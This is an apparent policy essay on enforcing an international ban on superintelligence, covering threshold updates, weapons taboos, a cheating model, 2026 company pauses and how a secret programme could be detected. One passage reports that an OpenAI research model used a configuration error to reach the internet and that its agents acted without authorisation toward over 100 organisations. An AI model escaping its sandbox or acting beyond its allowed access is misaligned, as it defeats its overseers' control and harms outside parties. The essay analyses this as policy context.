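Progress can also come in jumps. According to the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. An annual review could deal with steady improvement but might come too late after a jump of that size.

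### Who could change the limits

If an AI treaty took as long to update as the CWC took to list the Novichoks, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about twelvefold in the meantime at a threefold annual rate, and nearly sixtyfold at a sixfold rate. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of its technical body immediately change the training thresholds, the limit on unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval.

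The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold but allows exceptions and updates. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer operations does. The Commission can also change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

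| | Who makes the change | Fastest route | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CWC schedules** | Member states | Usually about a year from the proposal | Any member can force a decision by the full conference |
| **MIRI draft's limits** | Head of the technical body, then the Executive Council | Immediately, for 30 days | The United States or China |
| **EU's 10²⁵ presumption** | European Commission | About three months after the Commission acts | A majority of the Parliament's members, or a qualified majority of governments |

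The European procedure is probably the best of the three at balancing speed with consent, because no single government can block a change. But EU members have already accepted a common parliament and court, and a mistaken threshold in EU law means extra paperwork for a developer rather than a ban. The United States and China would be much less willing to let an international official outlaw one of their companies' training runs.

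The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but has no power to set limits. Governments can easily accept a panel like this because they are free to ignore it. The panel's estimates could still help a treaty body defend an unpopular change.

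Some environmental treaties speed up amendments by letting members opt out of them. Under the agreement on African-Eurasian migratory waterbirds, a two-thirds majority can change an annex, and the change takes effect after 90 days except for members that enter a reservation, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment of Annexes 2 and 3 and Table 1*. Opt-outs can work for birds because each country that protects them helps, but a ceiling on AI training would be useless if the country with the most chips opted out.

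A better option might be to change what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency reduction lapses after 30 days if either power refuses to approve it, and the looser limit returns. The treaty could instead keep the lower limit unless the Council voted to reverse it, much as a challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it. It could also lower the ceiling by a fixed percentage every year unless members agreed otherwise. Either rule would make delay less attractive to a government that wanted looser limits, but would also require governments to trust the technical body much more when they signed.

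Under the CWC, a new chemical mostly escapes routine inspections until somebody adds it to the schedules. The draft already does the opposite for training techniques, forbidding a new method until the technical body adds it to the approved list. An out-of-date list would therefore block harmless research before it let a dangerous method through. But the list doesn't apply to runs below 10²², and at the sixfold rate a run equivalent to one at today's ceiling would fall below that level within three years.

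### Who the experts work for

Whoever updates an AI ban will need people who understand the newest training methods, and many of these people work for the companies the ban would regulate. Sofi observes that government has no one with technical depth comparable to that of the weapons specialists Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring. Frontier developers also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders who study only published models may underestimate how efficient training has become.

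A company's expert could use a seat on the technical body to argue for a ceiling just above their employer's next model, or to keep a competitor's technique off the approved list. Even an honest expert may find it hard to believe that their former team's work is dangerous. The OPCW's AI group included people from industry, and its members gave 10 of the 26 presentations it heard. That group could only advise, so governments could have rejected a biased recommendation, but a body that can change a limit overnight needs stricter rules about who sits on it.

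The EU's AI Act requires the members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. A treaty could do the same for its own panel and still make companies hand over data and answer the panel's questions. The panel would lose some expertise, though former employees could supply part of it if they had sold their shares and waited a few years. But their knowledge could be obsolete by then.

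Governments could also put pressure on the experts. In the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget and appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block a second term on its own. An official who wanted a second term might hesitate to lower a ceiling that either government wanted to keep.

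## Whether stigma alone could hold a ban

A ban that relied only on stigma would need no inspectors, and no compute thresholds for experts to keep revising. Governments could also agree to it without letting rivals into their data centres. The case for such a ban has three premises:

1. Stigma has restrained governments from using terrible weapons without any inspectors.
2. People can create the same kind of stigma around dangerous AI.
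3. Some governments and companies would still cheat, but the world could live with that.

The first premise holds up fairly well for using weapons but badly for developing them. This is a serious problem for an AI ban, because campaigners mostly want to stop development.

### Why armies left their gas unused

A *weapons taboo* is a norm so strong that governments treat using the weapon as unthinkable, even when it might help them win. The usual example is poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but provided no inspectors. In the Second World War the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas and kept it off the battlefield. (Japan did use it in China.)

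The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation in kind, the simplest explanation for why armies held back from using gas in the Second World War, doesn't fully explain it. American troops in the Pacific faced Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been extremely effective, and the United States didn't use it even though there was no threat of retaliation. Historians of the war usually give three reasons for the general restraint: threats of retaliation, revulsion among governments and the public, and armies that weren't ready to fight with gas. Price and Tannenwald add that revulsion and the law help explain why the armies weren't ready, since both kept gas from becoming ordinary equipment.

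It is hard to test whether stigma kept armies from using gas. An army might neglect gas because its officers find it disgusting or because the wind can blow it back over their own trenches, and the neglect would look the same. Price and Tannenwald argue that military staffs often rated gas favourably, so doubts about its usefulness can't fully explain the taboo. Stigma probably had a real effect, but nobody can say how large it was.

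The taboo against gas weapons began in 1899, when delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. They agreed largely because they didn't think the ban mattered much. Both sides used gas in the First World War. Afterwards, chemical companies and gas warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, which frightened people into wanting a ban. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a total ban on using gas first, although a committee of experts had recommended treating it like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats used its clause on gas as the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

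This history is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, because it shows that governments can ban a weapon before it exists and that a failed ban can become the basis for a better one. But the second attempt to ban gas came after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, people may not survive a failed ban to attempt another.

### What violations do to a taboo

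Price (2013), in *Taboo or not taboo*, argues that a norm can survive violations, depending on how violators justify themselves and how everyone else responds. Other governments paid relatively little attention when Iraq used gas in the 1980s, but the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 caused a widespread outcry. Both sides in Syria's civil war denied responsibility, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Price points out that about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not spurred any country to meaningful action, but a gas attack that killed 1,400 people did. He concludes that the attack strengthened the taboo.

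His optimism now looks misplaced. Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons for years and kept some of them hidden. In an interview, BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that violators who refused to admit using gas even helped the taboo, because their denials supported the idea that using it was aberrant. He may be right, but the taboo didn't protect the people of Khan Shaykhun. A denial shows that a government expects consequences if others believe it used gas, not that it will stop using it.

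The taboo has also protected some people better than others. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Many colonial powers likewise claimed that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars between Europeans, according to Trabucco's article for the Hoover Institution.

Trabucco also partly credits monitoring institutions for today's taboo on chemical weapons. The reaction to Syria is poor evidence for what stigma can do alone, because the CWC and its inspection system had been in force for sixteen years by then. The years between 1925 and 1997 are a better test, and they include both the restraint of the Second World War and the gassing of Ethiopians, Iranians and Kurds.

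### Nixon's choice in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Over the next three years it destroyed its whole stockpile, though no treaty required this and no inspector checked it. The American programme had just succeeded in producing weapons that worked after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology.

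Public pressure had been building since 1968, when nerve agent from an army testing ground in Utah killed thousands of sheep. Journalists and members of Congress began asking what else the army was doing. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germs were unpredictable weapons and that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them. By November 1969 nearly all of Nixon's advisers agreed, though the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not.

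The biggest scandals concerned chemical weapons, but Nixon kept a chemical arsenal and gave up the biological one. If stigma had been decisive, he would probably have given up both. Public disgust seems to have prompted him to consider giving up biological weapons, but he seems to have done so because their value was doubtful. The case is therefore a weak precedent for AI, because few presidential advisers would call advanced AI useless.

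### Use is visible and development usually isn't

Other countries can't shame a government for something they don't know about. A gas attack leaves victims who can show their injuries to doctors and journalists, but a laboratory that develops gas may leave no evidence outside its walls.

Countries have refrained from using stigmatised weapons more often than from building them. The Geneva Protocol's members mostly did not use gas, but they were free to stockpile it, and many did. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and Price and Tannenwald believe stigma is part of the reason. But the American military remained fully prepared to use them, and other countries built their own. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does ban development, but the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while they were members.

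Conditional promises also work better for preventing use than for preventing development. Many governments joined the Geneva Protocol with a reservation that let them use gas if an enemy used it first. They could wait because they would know if their own soldiers had been gassed. A government that promised not to build superintelligence as long as its rivals didn't would have no such signal, and might start its own project because of a rumour.

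Some AI norms would cover visible acts. If a company published the weights of a model that could help design nerve agents, anyone could download and test it, so critics could identify and shame the company. A ban on superintelligence is different. Its supporters fear that people could lose control of the system soon after building it, so a norm against using it would come too late.

### Could people feel the same way about AI?

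The taboos on gas and germs had several supports that dangerous AI mostly lacks:

| Support | Gas and germs | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Disgust** | Most people find the weapons horrible | Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week |
| **Doubtful military value** | Germs were unpredictable, and officers disagreed about gas | Governments expect AI to make them richer and stronger |
| **A clear line** | Any use of poison gas in battle breaks the rule | Nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins |
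| **Professional ethics** | Few scientists want to be known for making poisons | Building the best model brings money and prestige |

Disgust is the easiest of these to change. Germany defended its use of chlorine in the First World War as no crueller than shelling. In the American debate over the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed said it was more humane to blind enemies for an hour with gas than to stab them with bayonets. By the 1980s not even Iraq made that argument. Price doubts that death by gas is necessarily worse than death by other weapons, and attributes the taboo to history and politics. If people learned to see gas as uniquely terrible, they could presumably learn to see some kinds of AI that way.

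AI companies' own warnings might help create a stigma. In the 1920s the poison gas lobby tried to win support by describing its product as terrifying, but this strengthened the case for a ban. The heads of AI companies also warn that their products could be catastrophically dangerous, and the public may believe them.

The other supports are harder to supply. According to BackStory, the longer chemical weapons existed without being used, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them. But AI developers release new models every few months, and each harmless release makes the next seem more normal. The lack of a clear line makes this worse, because a developer can always claim that its next model falls a little short of superintelligence, whereas a soldier who opens a gas cylinder knows that he has used gas.

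Governments also need to fear the same thing. Lewis argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis inspired a generation of arms agreements because American and Soviet leaders both remembered the Second World War and feared another global war. He sees no similar shared view of the risks of AI. A disaster might create one, but the ban is meant to prevent disasters.

A stigma against narrower uses of AI would be easier to create, because it could build on existing taboos. Most people already think it is wrong to make nerve gas and will probably think it is wrong to build a model for that purpose. It would be much harder to persuade them that it is wrong to build a system intended to cure cancer.

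### When scientists stopped themselves

The best evidence for the second premise comes from biology. In 1974 a group of American researchers publicly asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules that would let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They did this without a treaty or inspectors. In January 2012, researchers studying how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals agreed to pause some of their experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

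These cases show that professional norms can stop development as well as use, at least for a while. The researchers were worried, and most of them worked in an open scientific community where colleagues would notice if they cheated. But neither group gave up its subject, and they lost little by waiting a year or so. The earlier pause also did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme.

Some of the same conditions exist for AI. Many employees of frontier developers have asked for tools to slow AI down, and people with very different politics have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, though their signatures don't measure what most voters think. AI companies also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so researchers' disapproval could make it harder for a company to hire and keep them.

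Anthropic's Dario Amodei claims that this already works. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want the job. Also, the researchers who most strongly disapprove of building powerful AI are probably the least likely to work at a company that builds it, so their views have less influence there.

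### A simple model of cheating

The third premise concerns how much cheating would remain. Suppose a government gains G if it violates a ban without getting caught, and loses C if others catch it. If it thinks the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × C

This is positive when *p* is below G/(G + C). For instance, if G is 10 and C is 30, the government will cheat whenever it thinks the chance of detection is below 10/40, or 0.25.

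Now add a stigma cost, S, that the government bears whether or not anyone finds out. Its leaders might feel guilty, or its best scientists might refuse to take part. The government then cheats when *p* is below (G − S)/(G + C). A stigma cost of 4 lowers the threshold to 6/40, or 0.15. The effect is much smaller when there is more to gain:

| Gain from cheating (G) | Stigma cost (S) | Government cheats if chance of detection is below |
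|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.74 |

If foreign spies have a 20% chance of catching a cheat and G is 10, stigma is enough to make a government comply when it would otherwise cheat. When G is 100, the government cheats with or without stigma. To bring the threshold back down to 0.15, the value assigned to stigma would have to be about 80, twenty times as large.

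The effect of stigma also depends on whether leaders feel guilt or worry only about their reputation. If they worry only about their reputation, the loss of 4 applies only when they get caught, so it is added to C. With G at 10, the threshold then falls only from 0.25 to about 0.23. A secret programme mostly avoids damage to reputation, so a norm against development depends more on conscience.

All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that could push the result in either direction:

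- **Fear of rivals.** A government that suspects others of cheating may think it will fall behind if it complies. This has the same effect as raising G, so suspicion can spread cheating even if the first suspicion was wrong.
- **Leaks.** Employees who find a project shameful may report it. Stigma would then raise *p* as well as S.
- **Success.** A country that secretly built superintelligence might become too powerful to punish. If C fell to zero, with G at 100 and S at 4, the government would cheat unless it thought the chance of detection was at least 0.96.
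- **Fear of the technology.** Leaders who expected to lose control of a superintelligent system would see G as negative, and would have no reason to build one even if nobody could catch them.

The last point suggests that campaigners may do better by persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous to its builder than by making it shameful to build. The two efforts overlap, but the first works even on leaders who don't care what others think of them.

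The model also leaves out how much harm each violation does. Suppose ten developers could build a banned system and each has an independent 5% chance of cheating in a given year. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The world might tolerate that under a ban on models that help hackers, since programmers could repair many of the weaknesses that one illegal model found. It would be terrible under a ban on superintelligence, if the ban's supporters are right that a single system could cause a catastrophe. A secret stockpile of germs is less dangerous in this respect, because a government can keep one for decades without releasing it.

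### Pledges and pauses in 2026

AI companies' voluntary promises are a small test of norms without enforcement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without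 help from regulators.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that the company was responsible for giving people a different impression. Either Anthropic withdrew a firm promise before it had to keep it, or the promise was never as firm as it sounded, and neither possibility is encouraging for a ban that relies on promises.

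OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in 2026, but only after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed the pause was still in force. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Since the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI has also been reviewing what its models did, and it has told more than 100 organisations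 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Self-interest can explain most of this. A company whose agents break into other organisations' computers risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so it would want to fix the problem even without a norm against dangerous AI. Norms may have affected how quickly OpenAI acted and how much it disclosed, but the pause doesn't show that the company would give up a valuable model that worked as intended.

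Anthropic's restraint in November is harder to explain this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the company's voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of training its next one by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the training delay proactive, not a response to a particular safety risk, and wrote that holding back models had been costly.

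*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. The company had been on the stock market for eleven days and faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as its closest allies. One rise in the share price is weak evidence of why Anthropic acted, and the company couldn't have been sure that investors would approve. But if restraint pleases investors, critics and potential recruits, it is hard to tell whether a company is acting on principle or because it is good business. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

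A more convincing test would be a company that gave up a large gain for a long time, without an accident forcing it to, while its rivals carried on. None of these pauses meets that standard. Anthropic's policy now says it will delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' protections, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. A norm-only ban would leave it with the same problem, because its rivals would have no duty to let anyone check.

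## Biopreparat and what a secret AI programme would look like

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) from the day it took effect in 1975, and for more than fourteen years no other government could prove it. This is the largest known case of a state cheating on a norm-only ban. It gives some idea of how a government might cheat on an AI ban and how others might find out, although they could have much less time to react.

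### A weapons programme behind a drug company

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony for the US Congress based on a book Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, sets out this history. Britain's original draft of the treaty would have banned research as well as weapons, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed that clause and the one on inspections.

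The expansion was meant to use genetic engineering to produce germs that were hardier and more virulent, and that could defeat an enemy's vaccines, antibiotics and detectors. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, to manage this secret work, code-named Ferment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates its founding to 1973, though other accounts say 1974. Biopreparat also made medicines and vaccines. Roughly half of its staff developed new weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes, so a visitor could have seen plenty of genuine civilian research.

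Biopreparat was one of the programme's four parts, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the other three. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across all four, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, while the Federation of American Scientists counts about 40 in Biopreparat alone. The two presumably define a facility differently. Estimates of the total staff go as high as 65,000. At least seven or eight factories stood in reserve, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war.

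A small circle of senior scientists, staff officers and defence-industry officials kept the programme going and controlled what everyone else heard about it. Military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Politburo papers show that he knew the programme existed, but he denied it to Western leaders. Even if he had answered them frankly, he might have been wrong because of what the military had told him.

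### An accident and two defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 64 people died. The laboratory was not a Biopreparat site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but people can catch anthrax from meat, and no inspector had the right to visit. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility and Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised the Nixon administration, took a team to the city. The team found most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

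In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a large Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings long before this, but their purpose became clear only when people who had worked in them explained it.

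The American and British governments protested to Soviet leaders about the programme in March 1990, then raised it with them as many as fifteen times over the next sixteen months, mostly in private. Western leaders were negotiating German reunification with Gorbachev, who was also facing food shortages, independence movements and a rival in Yeltsin, and they had reasons not to humiliate him in public. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it, but he left the same officials in charge.

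By September 1992 more defectors had reported that the work was continuing. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Western governments did gain access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites by paying to convert them to civilian work.

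### Did American deception make it worse?

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

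Leitenberg's accounts of the effect differ somewhat. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes his book with Zilinskas as suggesting that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. In his testimony two years later, he concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 onwards and are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971. Both claims could be true. Soviet leaders may have decided to cheat for their own reasons, then made more anthrax because they thought the Americans were making it too.

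Soviet intelligence never found the imaginary American programme, but a failed search does little to reassure someone who expects the other side to hide things well. Under an AI ban, a rumour that a rival had a secret laboratory would be just as hard to disprove.

### Chips, power, money and people

A secret AI programme would need far fewer than 65,000 people. The table estimates what clusters of different sizes would need, using the chip speed assumed earlier (half of an H100's rated 16-bit speed) and a price of about $31,000 a chip. The last column gives the judgement from the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

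| H100s | Power | Cost of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | $3.1 billion | 6 hours | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | $310 million | 2 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | $31 million | 3 weeks | Unclear |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | $3 million | 8 months | Difficult at around this size and below |

The power figure for the largest cluster comes from Scher and Thiergart. A large government could easily hide even $3 billion in its defence budget, so the spending may leave little trace. Chips are easier to trace because few companies make them and each sale creates records. Electricity use is a good sign of a cluster only when the cluster is large. The people involved know what the work is for, which can't be determined from meter readings or photographs.

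Developers have exceeded the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations many times without catastrophe, so a project aiming for superintelligence would presumably need much more. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s about eight months.

### Finding a hidden data centre

The most reliable sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but give off so much heat that the building needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so such a small building with cooling towers looks odd from above. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips has no distinctive features on the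 outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, and these detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one verification method among several, which seems about right.

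Small sites are also harder to find because inspectors would have to rule out so many other buildings. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and inspectors could conceivably visit them all. There were an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

None of these works estimates how long a hidden data centre would go undetected. The MIRI draft says authorities could locate large data centres in days or weeks, assuming the host government helps. The Soviet programme lasted fourteen and a half years under the treaty before Pasechnik defected. That is a single case from a closed country, and a secret AI project could finish its work in far less time.

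Chip smuggling offers some real evidence on how much diversion goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them:

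- **Diversion.** Indictments and news reports describe chips worth nearly 300,000 H100s that went missing or allegedly left legal supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this for claims that may be false, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The median result was about 530,000.
- **Resale.** Journalists had found dozens of dealers selling banned chips in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median result was about 700,000.

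The diversion method assumes that only about a quarter of smuggled computing power has been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This is an informed guess that Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This share also differs from the chance of catching a secret AI project, because one discovery can expose years of earlier shipments while the chips stay where they are.

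These smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, most of them probably businesses that want to do ordinary AI work. But if a government gathered just 1% of the chips in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days. A treaty should make chips easier to track than export controls do, since China would have promised to help. But violations might be harder to detect. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and journalists can call them, whereas a secret government project has no need to advertise.

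Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic in their summary of *Plan A*, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. About 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, so a secret project would have very little to use. *Plan A* estimates that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Plan A* acknowledges that its team disagreed about this.

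### Prohibited work in a lawful data centre

A government could also do banned work inside a declared data centre. This is the closest AI equivalent of Biopreparat, because the building would have real customers and do mostly lawful work. Satellites and chip inventories would not reveal the banned work, because the government would already have disclosed the building's location and contents.

Inspectors would have to use the compute monitoring described earlier to work out what the chips were doing. They could also look for declarations that make no commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. They also suggest that inspectors check a data centre's design information, as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room with space for undeclared chips.

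*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that with a serious effort governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes requires them to build and install special verification hardware. If the report is right, cheating inside a declared building will be easiest in a treaty's first years. Afterwards, declared buildings could become the riskiest places to cheat, because a trustworthy recorder would preserve evidence of a computing job for as long as inspectors wanted it, whereas a technician can clean a fermenter in a day.

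### A few researchers with an idea

A small group working on better algorithms might need only ordinary computers. The MIRI draft says a determined intelligence service would probably notice a big project with many researchers and chips, but that a handful of people exploring a new approach to AI would be much harder to find.

The draft would address this by keeping track of researchers. The drafters counted 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading families of models. After allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in organisations whose work looks similar.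 One precedent is an international centre, set up in 1994, that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

Keeping track of 5,000 people is feasible, though they would find it unpleasant. But an important new idea might come from someone who isn't being tracked. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

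A sudden stop in publication can also be a sign of a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Inspectors could ask why a well-known AI researcher suddenly stopped publishing. This sign is weaker than it would have been ten years ago, because frontier developers now keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

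Investigators would get a second chance when the group needed a cluster to use its idea, unless the idea was so efficient that a very small cluster would be enough.

### Whistleblowers and asylum

The more people a secret project employs, the more likely one of them is to talk. Suppose each employee has the same small chance of reporting it in any year and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* employees reports it within *t* years is:

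1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

where *q* is each person's yearly chance of reporting. Over five years, this gives:

| People who know | If 1 in 10,000 reports each year | If 1 in 1,000 reports each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92% | Almost certain |
| 500 | 22% | 92% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% |

The Soviet record suggests that the lower rate may be realistic for a police state. If 65,000 people had worked in the programme from 1975 until Pasechnik left, they would have put in about 950,000 years of work for one senior defector. Most of them probably didn't know enough to report anything useful, and few could travel. If only 1% did know enough, the rate among those people was about 1 in 9,500 a year. (The 1% is invented, and the real decisions were not independent, since a frightened workforce stays silent together.)

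A treaty can try to make people more likely to report violations. Article X of the MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and officials, and also protects their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and makes retaliation itself a violation. Members must offer whistleblowers asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. MIRI also considered paying them, but worried that this would look like bribing citizens to betray their countries.

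The asylum clause has American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors and their immediate families each year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection, even though its inspectors have relied on information from member states to find undeclared sites.

These clauses are weakest in a country running a secret project, where they matter most, because its government is unlikely to issue travel documents to the engineer who exposed it. The draft also requires its technical agency to protect a whistleblower's identity, but this conflicts with the agency's duty to share everything with the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer told the agency about a secret Chinese cluster, Beijing might be able to identify her from what she knew, even if the agency removed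 her name. The draft should exempt these reports from the sharing rule. Until it does, a sensible whistleblower would go to a foreign government instead, as Pasechnik did.

A secret AI project may still leak more than Biopreparat did. The MIRI drafters point out that people secretly building superintelligence might fear it, and many employees of frontier developers have already publicly asked for ways to slow AI down. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources with first-hand knowledge more important, because technical spying will become cheap but fake information will flood what it collects.

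### A weapon in storage and a system in use

The stockpile gave the Soviet Union no advantage in most of the years it existed. The reserve factories needed up to a year's notice, and Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach any of the continental United States except Alaska. Its discovery badly damaged Western governments' trust, but they had not lost a war. By contrast, a trained AI system could start helping its owner on the day it was finished, by breaking into foreign networks or designing its own successor, and outsiders might not notice.

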